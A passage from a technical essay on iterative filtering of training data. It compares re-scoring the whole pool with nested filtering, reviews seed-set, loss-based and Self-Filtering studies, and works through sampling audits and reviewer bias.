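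The code pages gave disappointing results in an outside test. *Essential-Web v1.0* further trained a 2.3-billion-parameter model on Python code mixed with one of several web datasets. These included the 49 billion tokens of OpenCoder pages that Huang and colleagues had extracted from FineWeb, an existing web corpus. The choice of web dataset made no clear difference to how well the model wrote code. On multiple-choice questions about computer science, the model trained on the OpenCoder pages scored 27.7% and one trained on general web text scored 32.0%, a difference within the margin of error. A model trained on a dataset that Essential AI had selected by subject and quality scored 47.0%.

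Adding wanted pages to the seed set helps the classifier find pages it misses, but doesn't teach it to reject the bad pages it lets through. *Every Sample Matters* (2025), Ant Group's report on a coding model, describes this problem. The team began with 500,000 StackOverflow pages and 500,000 random ones, searched 280 billion Common Crawl pages, and found the results poor on inspection. They then scored pages instead of marking addresses, using language models to rate a sample of both random and collected pages for relevance, educational value and cleanliness. Pages that scored at least 3 out of 5 became wanted examples, and the rest became unwanted ones.

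This gave the classifier about a million examples of each kind, and the unwanted ones now included pages that the first version had wrongly accepted. The team inspected the results and still found too little improvement. They solved this by re-scoring the pages from the second stage with a larger classifier and keeping only those with the top score, which left 66 billion tokens. Better examples could not make up for the limits of fastText here, and because the larger classifier scored only pages that fastText had already selected, it could not recover any that fastText had missed.

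### When the test resembles the seed set

Zhou and colleagues found that a classifier can score well on a test even when its seed set is narrow. Like Shao and colleagues, they started with OpenWebMath and random web pages. Their classifiers easily reached an F1 score above 90% on 20,000 test pages from the same sources. Such a test measures how well a classifier tells OpenWebMath from random pages. If OpenWebMath lacks a certain kind of mathematics, so do the test's positive examples, and a classifier can reject all mathematics of that kind without lowering its score.

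MegaMath therefore added a second test, drawn from research papers, a question-and-answer site, Wikipedia and textbooks. The average F1 score on this test was only 81.8%. It rose to 98.8% after the text was standardised, for instance by treating capital and small letters alike, and the training was adjusted. The new test is a clear improvement, but it covers well-known kinds of source and MegaMath includes only English, so it can't show how a filter treats informal writing or mathematics in other languages.

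The seed set was also narrow in time. Zhou and colleagues developed the first classifier on a single Common Crawl snapshot, and it worked well there but was less accurate on all 99. For the second round, they had a language model label documents from every snapshot and added worked solutions to the wanted examples. No people marked addresses in this round. In small training runs, the new classifier selected better data than the old one. Sampling equally from each snapshot helped slightly, and the worked solutions helped much more. But the newly labelled documents had all passed the first filter, so nothing that filter had rejected, even with its loose threshold, could widen the seed set.

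The resulting web corpus is large, at 264 billion tokens, but its results in other teams' tests have been uneven. *Essential-Web v1.0* trained models on several mathematical datasets and tested them on GSM8K, a set of school word problems. Training on the highest-scoring tenth of MegaMath's web pages gave 9.8%, compared with 14.6% for OpenWebMath, the source of the seed set, and 26.4% for FineMath, a corpus selected for clear explanations at school and early university level. *Essential-Web v1.0* notes that selecting for that level directly favours tests like GSM8K. A developer who judges a wider seed set only by such benchmarks could easily conclude that the widening had failed, because the benchmarks don't measure coverage of unusual material.

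Counting how many known good pages a filter finds is a more direct test. *Essential-Web v1.0* did this with 42 mathematical and 30 programming web addresses that people had checked. A fastText classifier trained in a single round found 74.6% of the mathematical pages but only 25.2% of the programming pages. People had chosen addresses where at least 90% of the pages were on the subject, so the test, like the 10% rule, leaves out mixed sites such as the university's. A better test would also include pages from such sites and from languages and communities that contributed nothing to the seed set.

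### Using other people's filters instead

Karimi Mahabadi, Satheesh and colleagues (2025), in *Nemotron-CC-Math*, tried a classifier like DeepSeekMath's and gave it up. Less than 1% of Common Crawl is mathematical, so people have to read many pages to find enough examples. The classifier also has to use little enough compute to run on every page. Whenever the researchers raised its recall, its precision fell drastically.

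The mathematics test in *Essential-Web v1.0* shows how sharply precision can fall as recall rises. Lowering the classifier's threshold from 0.5 to 0.1 raised recall from 74.6% to 98.5%, but it also raised the share of the pool that was kept from 3.8% to 47.9%. If about 0.5% of the pool is mathematical, roughly one kept page in ten was mathematical at the higher threshold and one in a hundred at the lower. The test used simple classifiers and did not widen the seed set, so later rounds of DeepSeekMath's method may have done better.

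Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues instead combined the web addresses from four existing mathematical datasets, including OpenWebMath, FineMath and MegaMath. They fetched the 229.5 million original pages and extracted the text again with a method that preserves equations and code. After quality filtering and removing duplicates, they had 101 million documents with 133 billion tokens. An eight-billion-parameter model trained with this corpus scored 44.2% on MATH, a set of competition problems, compared with 34.6% when trained with the best of the other corpora. The better text extraction may explain much of the gain, so the result doesn't show how much combining the addresses contributed.

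Pooling datasets helps if their filters make different mistakes, but these filters are related. MegaMath took its first examples from OpenWebMath, and Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues note that FineMath reused OpenWebMath's processing pipeline. Their later quality filter was FineMath's classifier, which favours material for middle and high schools. The finished corpus draws on 980,922 websites, but 100 of them supply 43% of the documents.

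## Scoring the whole pool again or only what is left

A better seed set improves the next classifier, but that classifier can recover documents already rejected only if the developer runs it on them. Re-scoring the whole pool includes those documents, whereas nested filtering, which Young proposes, scores only the documents that are left.

In the earlier example, the pool had 70 good dialect documents and the first filter kept 40. Suppose the developer adds dialect examples to the seed set, and the new classifier accepts 80% of the good dialect documents it scores. If it scores the whole pool, it keeps 56. In a nested loop, at most 40 can remain, however good the new classifier is.

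The drawback of re-scoring is that rejected spam can return too. Suppose the second filter is exactly as accurate as the first, but makes its mistakes independently:

| | Wanted documents kept | Spam kept |
|---|---|---|
| After the first round | 600 | 40 |
| After a nested second round | 514 | 5 |
| After a second round that re-scores the pool | 600 | 40 |

Re-scoring the whole pool with an equally good filter only swaps some documents for others, so it is worthwhile only if the filter improves. Nested filtering, which scores only what is left, gets stricter even when the filter doesn't improve. But for ordinary quality filtering, where missing some spam does little harm, re-scoring the whole pool is usually safer.

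Re-scoring also takes more computing. If each round keeps 64% of what it scores, five nested rounds starting with 1,000 documents require about 2,500 scores, while five rounds of re-scoring require 5,000. Whether this matters depends on the classifier. In their paper on *Ultra-FineWeb*, a corpus of English and Chinese web text, Wang, Fu and colleagues (2025) estimate that fastText can process 15 trillion tokens in 1,000 hours on a machine with 80 processors and no GPU, and that a classifier built on a language model would need about 6,000 GPU hours for the same amount of text.

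Permanently removing items can harm a model even when the items are chosen at random. In *Beyond Loss Values*, Qin, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained image classifiers on CIFAR-100, a collection of small pictures in 100 categories. Accuracy was 78.2% with all the pictures and 69.7% when they permanently dropped a random 70%. When they drew a new random 30% for each pass through the data, accuracy was 75.2%, because the model eventually saw most of the pictures. This advantage depends on training for many passes, so a model that sees each item only once would gain nothing from redrawing.

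### Why rare items can look like noise

Re-scoring matters partly because filters can reject good items. Many filters use a score that depends on what a model has already learned, such as its loss, which measures how badly the model predicts an item. A language model tends to have a high loss on garbled text, but it may also have one on well-written text in a dialect it has rarely seen.

Similarity scores have the same weakness. CLIP models turn a picture and a caption into two vectors, and a filter can use the vectors' similarity as its score. A low score can mean that the caption doesn't match the picture, or that the model doesn't recognise what the picture shows. Nicolicioiu and colleagues cite earlier findings that OpenAI's CLIP struggles with subjects that became common after its training, such as Covid-19 and the game Wordle. An accurate caption for a picture of a Wordle grid could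 therefore score as badly as a wrong one.

*InfCLIP* (2026) scores captioned pictures by their value for a chosen task. When the target was ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, the low scorers included pictures with mismatched or very generic captions. Low scorers also tended to be less relevant to ImageNet's categories, so a good picture of an unusual subject could be among them.

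Qin and colleagues report results that help to separate the two effects. One of the methods they compared keeps the pictures with the lowest loss. They tested it on CIFAR-100 with its standard labels, which they treat as correct, and with labels that contain real human errors:

| Pictures dropped | Standard labels, lowest loss kept | Standard labels, random choice | Labels with errors, lowest loss kept | Labels with errors, random choice |
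|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 71.3% | 73.8% | 58.0% | 53.3% |
| 50% | 65.8% | 72.1% | 56.1% | 51.8% |
| 70% | 55.7% | 69.7% | 49.8% | 45.9% |

When the labels had errors, choosing by loss beat choosing at random, so loss helps find noise. The standard labels had almost no noise, and there the same method did worse than random choice because it dropped the hard pictures. At 70% the difference was 14 points.

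Dohmatob (2026), in *Hard Way, The Only Way*, proves for a simplified classification problem that, with plentiful data, the best strategy is to discard almost everything except the hardest examples. But a developer who keeps the items with the highest loss will also keep the noise. In the comparison by Qin and colleagues, a method that favours pictures with large errors reached 40.2% on the faulty labels after dropping 30% of the data, compared with 53.3% for random choice.

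Qin and colleagues propose scoring pictures by how their loss changes during training. As a model improves, its loss on a hard but correctly labelled picture usually falls, while its loss on a mislabelled one moves erratically. The score is the correlation between a picture's loss over the last 25 passes and the average loss on a small reference set with correct labels. They added it to an existing method that repeatedly chooses which pictures to skip. On the labels with human errors, accuracy rose from 56.1% to 59.4% when the method skipped about 30% of the pictures. Someone must check that the reference labels are correct. A rare kind of picture that the model learns late, or never learns, could still look mislabelled.

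Rare items don't always score badly, however. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) found that short descriptions of what objects look like tended to have higher similarity scores when they matched fewer of CLIP's training captions. Rare descriptions may be more specific and so easier to match to a picture. A developer therefore has to measure how a filter treats each kind of rare material.

### How Self-Filtering works

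Nicolicioiu and colleagues designed a loop called Self-Filtering on the assumption that a model can't reliably tell hard items from noise early in training. The model's selections can change as it learns, and low-scoring items stay in the training data at a lower weight.

Alternating between training and selection is an older idea. Nicolicioiu and colleagues cite a 2019 paper by Yanyao Shen and Sujay Sanghavi on iterative trimmed loss minimisation. In this method, a developer trains a model, keeps the examples with the lowest loss, retrains on those, and selects again. Shen and Sanghavi tested it on small image collections and proved that it recovers the right answer for a family of simple statistical models. The method leaves out the examples with the highest loss, so it risks losing the hard ones.

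Self-Filtering was tested on DataComp, a benchmark for comparing ways of selecting captioned pictures. Its small pool lists 12.8 million web addresses, of which 11.49 million still worked. The loop has four steps:

1. Train a new CLIP model on 12.8 million examples drawn from the pool, or slightly more than one pass.
2. Use that model to score every pair of picture and caption in the pool.
3. Add a second copy of the top 30% to the pool, and draw a new training set of the original size from the result.
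4. Continue training the same model on the new set, then return to step 2.

The main experiment ran for eight rounds. The loop uses no other model and no human labels, and nobody checks a sample.

Self-Filtering is more a form of data mixing than a strict filter, because it doubles the weight of the top 30% of pairs while still drawing on the rest. The top 30% supply about 46% of each new training set. A pair outside the top 30% appears 0.77 times on average, compared with once if there were no selection. A wrongly rejected pair therefore loses about a quarter of its usual weight, and can regain it in the next round.

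### Whether later rounds chose better data

Nicolicioiu and colleagues ran a separate test without mixing to find out whether the selected data improved. In each round, they trained a model from scratch and used it to select the top 30% of the whole pool for the next model. The score is an average over 38 tasks, such as recognising objects and matching pictures to captions. The ± figures are standard deviations over three training runs.

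| Training data | Examples seen | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Whole pool (round 1) | 12.8 million | 13.5 ± 0.3 |
| Top 30% chosen by the round 1 model | 12.8 million | 14.6 ± 0.4 |
| Top 30% chosen by the round 2 model | 12.8 million | 15.4 ± 0.3 |
| Top 30% chosen by the round 3 model | 12.8 million | 15.6 ± 0.3 |
| Top 30% chosen by OpenAI's CLIP | 12.8 million | 15.8 ± 0.2 |
| Whole pool, one longer run | 51.2 million | 18.4 ± 0.9 |

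The rise from 13.5 to 14.6 shows that one round of filtering helped. The evidence for filtering again is the further rise to 15.4, which is about twice the reported spread. The final rise to 15.6 is within the spread, as is the remaining gap to OpenAI's much more heavily trained model.

The longer run, which used as much training as the four rounds together, did better than any of the filtered ones. A developer who repeats the loop only to get a better filter would therefore be better off training one model for longer. This is why Self-Filtering continues with the same model instead of starting again. The comparison leaves out the compute used to score the pool.

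Every selection in this test came from the whole pool, with no nested loop for comparison, so the results don't show how much of the gain came from re-scoring. A nested loop that kept 30% each time would have left only 2.7% of the pool after three selections, or about 310,000 pairs.

### What happened to the discarded pairs' value

A second experiment compared filtering with mixing over a longer period of training, in which every model saw 102.4 million examples. The table also gives accuracy on ImageNet:

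| Training data | Average score | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Top 30% chosen by OpenAI's CLIP | 17.3 ± 0.9 | 7.3 ± 0.2 |
| Whole pool | 19.0 ± 1.1 | 9.0 ± 0.1 |
| Whole pool plus a second copy of that 30% | 19.6 ± 1.1 | 9.8 ± 0.0 |
| Self-Filtering over eight rounds | 19.2 ± 1.1 | 9.6 ± 0.1 |
| Final Self-Filtering mix, new model | 19.7 ± 0.9 | 9.9 ± 0.1 |

Training on the filtered pairs alone gave the worst result, 1.7 points below the whole pool, a difference larger than either standard deviation. The averages for the other four rows are within one standard deviation of each other, so they don't show that mixing is better than using the whole pool unfiltered. On ImageNet the standard deviations are much smaller, and both mixes clearly beat the whole pool. But ImageNet consists of photographs in set categories, so a gain there is weak evidence about the tail.

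The selection by OpenAI's CLIP beat the whole pool by 15.8 to 13.5 in the shorter test but lost by 17.3 to 19.0 in the longer one. By then the model had seen each selected pair about 30 times, compared with nine times for each pair in the whole pool. Mohri and colleagues found a similar reversal with web text. A developer who judges each round by a short training run may therefore discard too much, and in a nested loop could not recover the discarded material when planning the full run.

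A new model trained on the final mix did at least as well as the model in the loop that produced the mix. This suggests that the benefit comes from the data and not from their order during training. The final model could also select from unseen pictures. On a separate set of 12.8 million pairs, a mix based on its choices scored an average of 19.2, compared with 18.3 for the unfiltered set. The difference in average score is again within the spread, but the difference on ImageNet (8.6 against 7.4) is outside it.

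On a larger pool of 128 million pairs, Nicolicioiu and colleagues used a version of the loop that needs less compute. It works through the pool in ten parts, and in each round the current model scores only the next part. The mix again did better than either the unfiltered data or the selected pairs alone. But this version goes through the pool only once, so it never rescores a pair, and any protection for rare pairs comes only from keeping low-scoring pairs in the mix.

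None of these experiments measured what happened to particular groups. Nicolicioiu and colleagues give results for each task, but don't report which languages, regions or subjects the filter scored low, or how many rejected pairs later returned to the top 30%. They acknowledge that such a loop tends to select what confirms the model's current understanding, and they expect mixing to reduce this but not solve it. They suggest that different thresholds for different groups might help, but leave this to future research because it requires knowing each item's group.

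### When another round stops helping

Web text gives a similar picture of diminishing returns. For *Ultra-FineWeb*, Wang and colleagues trained a fastText classifier on carefully chosen wanted examples and raw web pages. They then used it to sort the raw pages into wanted and unwanted ones, and added the results to the training examples for a second classifier. A third classifier learned from the second in the same way. To compare them, the team trained a 1.2-billion-parameter model on about 100 billion tokens of the text that each classifier selected:

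| Classifier | Average of nine English tests | C-Eval (Chinese) | CMMLU (Chinese) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.3 | 34.0 | 32.4 |
| First | 44.8 | 33.6 | 35.8 |
| Second | 45.9 | 34.3 | 36.1 |
| Third | 45.7 | 34.3 | 35.1 |

The second classifier was slightly better than the first, although nearly half of its English gain came from a single test of common sense. The third brought no further gain. Wang and colleagues report no spread, so the small declines could be chance. They conclude that the choice of seed examples matters more than repeated refinement. After the first round, their new examples came only from the previous classifier's judgements, whereas people in the DeepSeekMath loop supplied pages that its classifier had missed.

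Wang and colleagues raised the English average further, to 46.3, by keeping only pages that several classifiers accepted. This works like nested filtering, because a single rejection excludes a page. Scores rose on science questions but fell on three tests of everyday knowledge and common sense, to below those of the model trained on unfiltered text. On PIQA, which tests knowledge of practical tasks, the score was 71.2 with the stricter filter and 73.3 with no filter. The stricter filter may have removed text about ordinary life.

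Later rounds may have done some harm in a study of fake news. In *Lifelong Evolution*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used a small classifier and a large language model to label posts about breaking news. If the two agreed and the small classifier was at least 85% confident, the team added the post and its label to a clean pool, then used that pool to train the classifier further. People labelled some of the least certain posts. In the next round, the models judged only the posts that were still uncertain.

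| Round | Posts in the clean pool | Posts still uncertain | Accuracy of the small classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,633 | 2,795 | 80.2% |
| 2 | 5,751 | 1,677 | 84.0% |
| 3 | 6,459 | 969 | 88.1% |
| 4 | 6,640 | 788 | 86.7% |
| 5 | 6,692 | 736 | 86.1% |

Unlike nested filtering, which never reconsiders a rejected post, this design never reconsiders an accepted one. A post that enters the clean pool with the wrong label keeps that label for the rest of the loop, and the classifier keeps learning from it. Zhou and colleagues blame the decline after round three on such errors, since most of the easy posts had been accepted by then.

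Their explanation is plausible, but the evidence is limited. The figures come from one set of posts, and the fourth round added only 181 of them to the clean pool. In the main experiment on the same posts, accuracy had a spread of 1.2 points, about the size of the drop from round three to round four. The results are better evidence that gains had stopped than that further rounds did harm. If the clean pool had also been re-scored, later models could have corrected the early labels.

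### Improving the filter before removing anything

A developer can also revise the filter repeatedly and remove documents only once, at the end. Kim, Oh and colleagues (2026) do this in *MetaCurate* with records of AI agents trying to fix software. Developers use these records to train other coding models. The filter has three parts: rules written as code, a list of criteria that a language model scores, and a formula that combines the results.

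In each round, a language model proposes changes to the filter. It bases them on pairs of records that the filter and a second language model, the judge, ranked differently, and on the judge's reasons. The new version replaces the old one only if it agrees with the judge clearly more often on a separate set of 5,674 pairs withheld from the proposing model. When the search ends, the final filter scores the full pool, so a bad rule in an early version causes no data loss as long as a later version corrects it.

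Kim and colleagues started one search with a single generic criterion and ran it for twelve rounds. To test the filter at different stages, they used it to choose 1,000 of 4,286 records and trained a nine-billion-parameter model on them. They measured its success on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems:

| Selection | Agreement with the judge on new records | Problems solved |
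|---|---|---|
| Random 1,000 | – | 61.7% ± 1.6 |
| Filter after round 3 | 83.0% | 62.4% ± 1.2 |
| Filter after round 6 | 83.9% | 62.0% ± 0.8 |
| Filter after round 9 | 84.4% | 63.3% ± 0.5 |
| Final filter | 89.6% | 64.0% ± 0.7 |
| All 4,286 records | – | 63.1% ± 1.2 |

Unlike in the other loops, agreement rose most in the last three rounds. This may be because the judge kept supplying new information, while the later *Ultra-FineWeb* classifiers learned from the labels of earlier ones. The final selection did better than a random one, but its lead over the full set is within the spread. On a second pool of 17,220 records, a filter from a new search scored 56.5%, compared with 52.9% for the random selection, and beat the full set by 2.5 points. These spreads come from testing one trained model three times, so they don't include variation from retraining.

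Kim and colleagues also show why a first version of a filter is a poor basis for permanent decisions. Two of the six criteria in a handwritten filter gave almost every record the same score, so they hardly affected the ranking. The formula for combining the scores mattered much more. Five reasonable formulas applied to the same scores produced different selections, and any two shared, on average, between 20 and 41 of their top 50 records.

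The judge is the weak point. If it scores an unusual but sound way of solving a problem too low, each round will train the filter to do the same. Kim and colleagues found that four language models used as judges agreed on 90–96% of the pairs where each gave a consistent answer. But language models share mistakes, so this agreement doesn't show that the judge was right.

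## Checking samples by hand

Two models can agree about a document and both be wrong, so people eventually have to read some of the documents themselves. They can read only a few hundred out of perhaps billions, and what they learn depends mostly on which group they sample from.

### What each pile can show

In the earlier example of 1,000 documents, the filter kept 600 wanted documents and 40 pieces of spam. Suppose a much harsher filter keeps 300 wanted documents and 20 pieces of spam. With both filters, 94% of the kept documents are wanted, so a sample of them, however large, wouldn't reveal that the first filter discarded 100 wanted documents and the harsher one 400. Sampling the discards would show the difference, because 28% of the first filter's discards are wanted, compared with 59% of the harsher one's.

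Young's proposed audit of the final corpus has this gap, though the gap matters less when the main aim is to keep dangerous text out.

To estimate recall, a developer has to sample both the kept and the discarded documents. The earlier spot-check of 50 documents from each pile implies that the filter kept about 602 wanted documents and lost about 101. The estimated recall is therefore 86%, which matches the true figure.

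When a filter drops most of the pool, a low error rate among the discards can still mean a large loss. Suppose it keeps 100 million documents out of a billion, and that 90% of the kept documents and 2% of the discards are good. The filter has lost 18 million good documents, a sixth of those in the pool. Someone who read 300 discards would find about six good ones and might well conclude that the filter was fine. Six in 300 is also an imprecise estimate, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.7% to 4.3%, or about 7 million to 39 million lost documents.

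From the second round on, it is also useful to check the documents whose status has changed. If a second filter re-scores the whole pool and is exactly as accurate as the first, but makes its mistakes independently, about 240 of the 1,000 documents change status. About 120 return, 86 of them wanted, and another 120 leave, 35 of them spam. About half the changes are therefore right, as expected from equally accurate filters. Each right change removes one error and each wrong change adds one, so the total number of errors falls only if more than half of the changes are right.

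The nested second round described earlier fails this test because only 29% of its removals are correct. It raises total errors from 140 to 191 if a lost document counts as much as a missed piece of spam.

A sample of changes can't reveal mistakes that both filters make. If both reject good documents in a certain dialect, those documents stay in the discards and never appear among the changes. A developer therefore still needs to read some documents from the full pile of discards in every round.

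### How many documents to read

If 1% of the documents in a pile were faulty, the chance of finding no faults in a random sample of 300 would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. So a reader who finds none in 300 can say with 95% confidence that the fault rate is below about 1%. For other sample sizes with no faults, this upper limit is roughly three divided by the number of documents read.

The table gives this limit for several sample sizes. It also gives the chance that a random sample of the pool contains nothing at all from a group that makes up 0.1% of it:

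| Documents read | Highest likely fault rate if none is faulty | Chance of missing a 0.1% group |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% | 95% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 90% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 74% |
| 500 | 0.6% | 61% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 37% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 5% |

A random sample of 300 documents is about as informative for a corpus of a billion documents as for one of 30,000, which makes spot-checks practical for large corpora. But a spot-check only limits the percentage of unwanted documents, and 1% of the 23.2 billion documents that CuraWeb kept would be 232 million. That number may be acceptable for spam but not for instructions for making a weapon.

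When readers do find good documents among the discards, their estimate of how common these are improves slowly as they check more. If 14 of 50 discarded documents are good, the sample rate is 28%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 17% to 42%. Narrowing that to within five percentage points either way takes about 310 documents, and halving that margin takes four times as many.

### Reading by group

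A random sample of 500 documents will probably contain none from a group that makes up 0.1% of the pool. A reader would have to read about 50,000 randomly chosen documents to find 50 from that group. If the developer can identify the group's documents, the developer can give the reader 50 of them directly.

The dialect in the earlier example shows why this helps, even for a group that is not very rare. The filter dropped 58 dialect documents, of which 30 were good, and 302 in the standard language, of which 70 were good. A random sample of 50 discards would include about eight in dialect, and about four of those would be good. Finding four good documents in eight is compatible with a true share of good documents anywhere from 16% to 84%, so the reader would learn almost nothing about the dialect.

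With 50 from each group, the reader would find about 26 good documents among the dialect discards and 12 among the others. Chance would rarely produce a gap that large. The developer can still estimate the total number of false removals by weighting each result by the number of discards in its group. 26/50 of 58 is 30 and 12/50 of 302 is 72, which add up to 102, close to the true 100. Without the weighting, the estimate would be 38% of the discards instead of 28%, because dialect makes up a much larger share of the sample than of the discards.

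*MADLAD-400* (2023) audited its multilingual document collection by language, which is a natural way to divide it. But sampling by group only works for groups that someone has thought to look for and can identify. If a language identifier misclassifies a dialect as garbled standard text, it will put those documents in the wrong group, and the people reading the samples will need to notice.

### A rule for accepting or rejecting a round

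*Iterative Data Curation with Theoretical Guarantees*, by Yrjänäinen, Jonasson and Magnusson, gives a formal rule for reviewing changes to a dataset. Each proposed revision consists of many individual edits. Automated tests run first because they take little effort. They check, for instance, that no file has been lost by accident, that the number of members of parliament is still right, and that old errors have not come back. A person then checks a random sample of n edits. If at least m are correct, the whole revision is accepted; otherwise, the dataset is left unchanged.

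For a filter, the equivalent of an edit would be a document that goes from kept to dropped, or the reverse. An automated test could use a list of documents that people have already judged worth keeping. If a new version of the filter drops any of them, it fails the test before anyone starts reading samples.

The table shows how often a revision passes with two different thresholds, each applied to a sample of 50 edits:

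| Share of edits that are correct | Passes if 25 must be correct | Passes if 35 must be correct |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 10% | under 0.1% |
| 50% | 56% | 0.3% |
| 60% | 94% | 10% |
| 80% | over 99.9% | 97% |

The lower threshold accepts most helpful revisions and rejects most harmful ones. The higher threshold almost never accepts a harmful revision, but it also rejects nine in ten revisions that are 60% correct.

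These figures assume one sample per revision. If a developer draws a new sample for the same revision after each rejection, a revision that is 40% correct has about an even chance of passing within seven attempts.

Yrjänäinen and colleagues prove that under this rule the probability that no errors remain approaches 100% as the rounds continue. They make five assumptions:

1. There is one true version of the data, and the number of errors is the number of edits needed to reach it.
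2. Each edit brings the data one step closer to the truth, takes it one step further away, or makes no difference, and the effects of several edits add up.
3. The person checking can tell which of these any single edit does.
4. The size of a revision is, on average, a proportion of the errors that remain. This proportion can vary, but it doesn't tend to shrink or grow over time.
5. The quality of each proposal is a fresh draw from the same distribution, independent of its size, and there is always some chance that most of its edits are correct.

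The number of errors then shrinks exponentially. Let E be the number of errors, λ the number of edits in an accepted revision divided by E, and r the share of those edits that are wrong. After the revision, the expected number of errors is

E × (1 − λ(1 − 2r))

For example, suppose there are 1,000 errors and each accepted revision makes 200 edits per 1,000 remaining errors, of which 75% are correct. The first revision fixes 150 errors and introduces 50, leaving 900. Each later revision also reduces the remaining errors by a tenth, so about 100 are left after 22 revisions. If more than half of the edits were wrong, the number of errors would grow exponentially. Sampling is meant to prevent this.

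The rarer good proposals are, the stricter the rule has to be. With a threshold of 30 out of 50, the condition in the proof requires about one proposal in 14 to be mostly correct, if those proposals are spread evenly between barely and perfectly correct. With 35 out of 50, one in 900 is enough. A threshold of exactly half, such as 25 out of 50, cannot satisfy the condition, because the formula divides by 2m − n, which is zero when m is half of n. The evidence that a threshold of half works comes from simulations.

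### Evidence from simulations and from the Swedish parliament

In one simulation, Yrjänäinen and colleagues generated a text of a million words and introduced about 10,000 errors by removing, adding and changing words. With a threshold of 25 out of 50, the errors fell exponentially. Without any check, when half the proposed edits were wrong on average, the mean number of errors stayed level but individual runs drifted further apart. When 62.5% of the proposed edits were wrong on average, the errors grew exponentially.

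The best threshold depended on the sample size. Requiring 60% of the sampled edits to be correct worked better than requiring 50% when samples had ten edits, but worse when they had 50. Checking helped even when most proposals were good. In a simulation where 94% of proposals would have improved the data, errors fell faster with the rule than without it.

One example is a corpus of Swedish parliamentary proceedings, with 17,938 records from 1867 to 2024 and more than 500 million words. Its curators run every proposed revision through automated tests and check a random sample of 50 edits. The number of speeches without an identified speaker has fallen over successive versions, except for one rise when the curators removed false matches. Errors in telling speech from notes and headings have fallen or stayed the same with each version.

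This shows that 50 readings per revision is a workable routine for a large corpus, but how much the readings contributed is unknown because nobody maintained a second copy of the corpus without them.

### Where the guarantee stops

Suppose a filtering round removes 100,000 documents, including 2,000 in one dialect that should all have been kept. Of the other removals, 90% are correct, so about 88% of all removals are correct. A random sample of 50 removals will contain one dialect document on average, and none 36% of the time. The round is almost certain to pass, even if the threshold is 35 correct removals out of 50.

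This doesn't contradict the theorem, which concerns the total number of errors. That number has fallen by more than 76,000, and the dialect may have disappeared in the process. According to the theorem, later revisions would eventually repair this damage too, but only because it assumes that every error has some chance of repair. A filter that misjudges a dialect once will probably do so again. In a nested loop, removals are final, so the damage can't be repaired and the number of errors can never fall below the number of false removals so far.

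Applying the rule to each group separately deals with the first problem. A sample of fifty removals from the dialect would contain no correct ones, so the round would fail.

Filtering can also break the assumption that the effects of edits add up. Suppose a pool has two copies of the only page on a village's history. A reader who sees one copy in the sample will approve removing it, because the other makes it redundant. Another reader approves removing the other copy for the same reason. Each decision is correct by itself, but together they delete the page. The same can happen with a rare topic, where losing any one document does little harm but losing all of them is serious. Even for ordinary text, the proof that effects add up needs extra conditions, including that no element of the text occurs twice.

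The hardest assumption to meet is that a true version exists. A person can look up whether a certain member of parliament gave a certain speech, but there is no such record of whether a web page is informative or well written. If two careful readers disagree about a removal, the number of errors depends on whose view counts, and there is no true version for the proof to converge on. A developer can still use the rule with a written criterion, but it then protects one reading of that criterion.

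### What reviewers miss

Another version of the theorem covers a reviewer who judges most edits correctly but approves a share ε of them regardless of content. The errors still disappear if the threshold rises from m to m / (1 − ε).

If a reviewer approves a fifth of all edits regardless of whether they are correct, a revision that is 40% correct will appear 52% correct. With a threshold of 25 out of 50, it will pass 66% of the time instead of 10%. The formula raises the threshold to 25 / 0.8, or 32 after rounding up, and the revision then passes about 6% of the time. In a simulation with the same level of noise, errors fell about as fast as with a perfect reviewer.

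Real reviewers are unlikely to err so evenly. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check figures for greenhouse gas emissions against tables from company reports. Each figure came with the words "according to the AI", but the researchers had written all the figures and planted the errors. Participants caught 82% of misspelled numbers and about 77% of numbers taken from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of the errors that required applying the rules they had been given.

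Judging whether a document meets a written criterion is much more like that last task than like spotting a typing error. If reviewers missed 69% of wrong removals, the formula would require 81 correct edits out of 50, which no sample of that size could meet. The developer would need clearer rules or better-trained reviewers.

Beck and colleagues also required some participants to supply the right number whenever they rejected one. These participants rejected fewer numbers overall, missing more errors but wrongly rejecting fewer correct figures, so their accuracy hardly changed. This suggests that agreeing and disagreeing with the filter should take equal effort in a spot-check. If only disagreements need a written reason, checkers will report fewer of them. Offering a bonus to the most accurate tenth of participants made no clear difference. People who had expressed doubts about AI in a survey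 a week earlier were more accurate than those who liked it.

Every participant in that experiment saw a suggestion, so it can't show how much the suggestions swayed them. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) reports a preregistered experiment that compared people who saw suggestions with people who didn't. The 410 participants read quotations from community conversations about Covid-19 vaccines and marked which of 20 themes each one contained. Five people read each quotation, and a theme counted if at least three of them chose it. Some groups also saw the themes that GPT-4 had chosen.

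| | Without suggestions | With GPT-4's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap between people's themes and GPT-4's | 40% | 81–87% |
| GPT-4's F1 score, with people's answers as the truth | 0.47 | 0.79 |
| Quotations marked "basing decisions on data" | 4 | 19 |

GPT-4's measured accuracy rose by two-thirds, even though its choices stayed the same, because people had adopted them. Telling participants that the suggestions came from an AI made little difference. Participants who saw suggestions were no faster but felt more confident. Agreement between reviewers does not reveal the problem, because seeing the same suggestions makes them agree with each other. When the interface already highlighted GPT-4's themes, the overlap among all five people's choices rose from 8% to 38%.

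Schroeder and colleagues studied themes in conversations, where several answers can be reasonable. Their participants were crowdworkers without special training, who saw labels rather than numerical scores. The effect on an expert judging obvious spam is probably smaller. But hiding the filter's score and decision from reviewers takes no extra work, and showing them could badly distort the measurement. If 28% of discards are good and reviewers defer to the filter in half of those cases, they will report that only 14% are good.

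It is also best to mix kept and dropped documents in one batch, so that reviewers can't tell from the grouping what the filter decided. Adding a few documents whose correct status is known would show how many mistakes the reviewers miss.

The same precaution applies if a language model does the checking. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) reports that an earlier score left in a model's prompt can make its judgment less independent. Such a score can easily end up there by accident, for instance as a tag attached to the document in a previous round.

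### How three projects have checked their models

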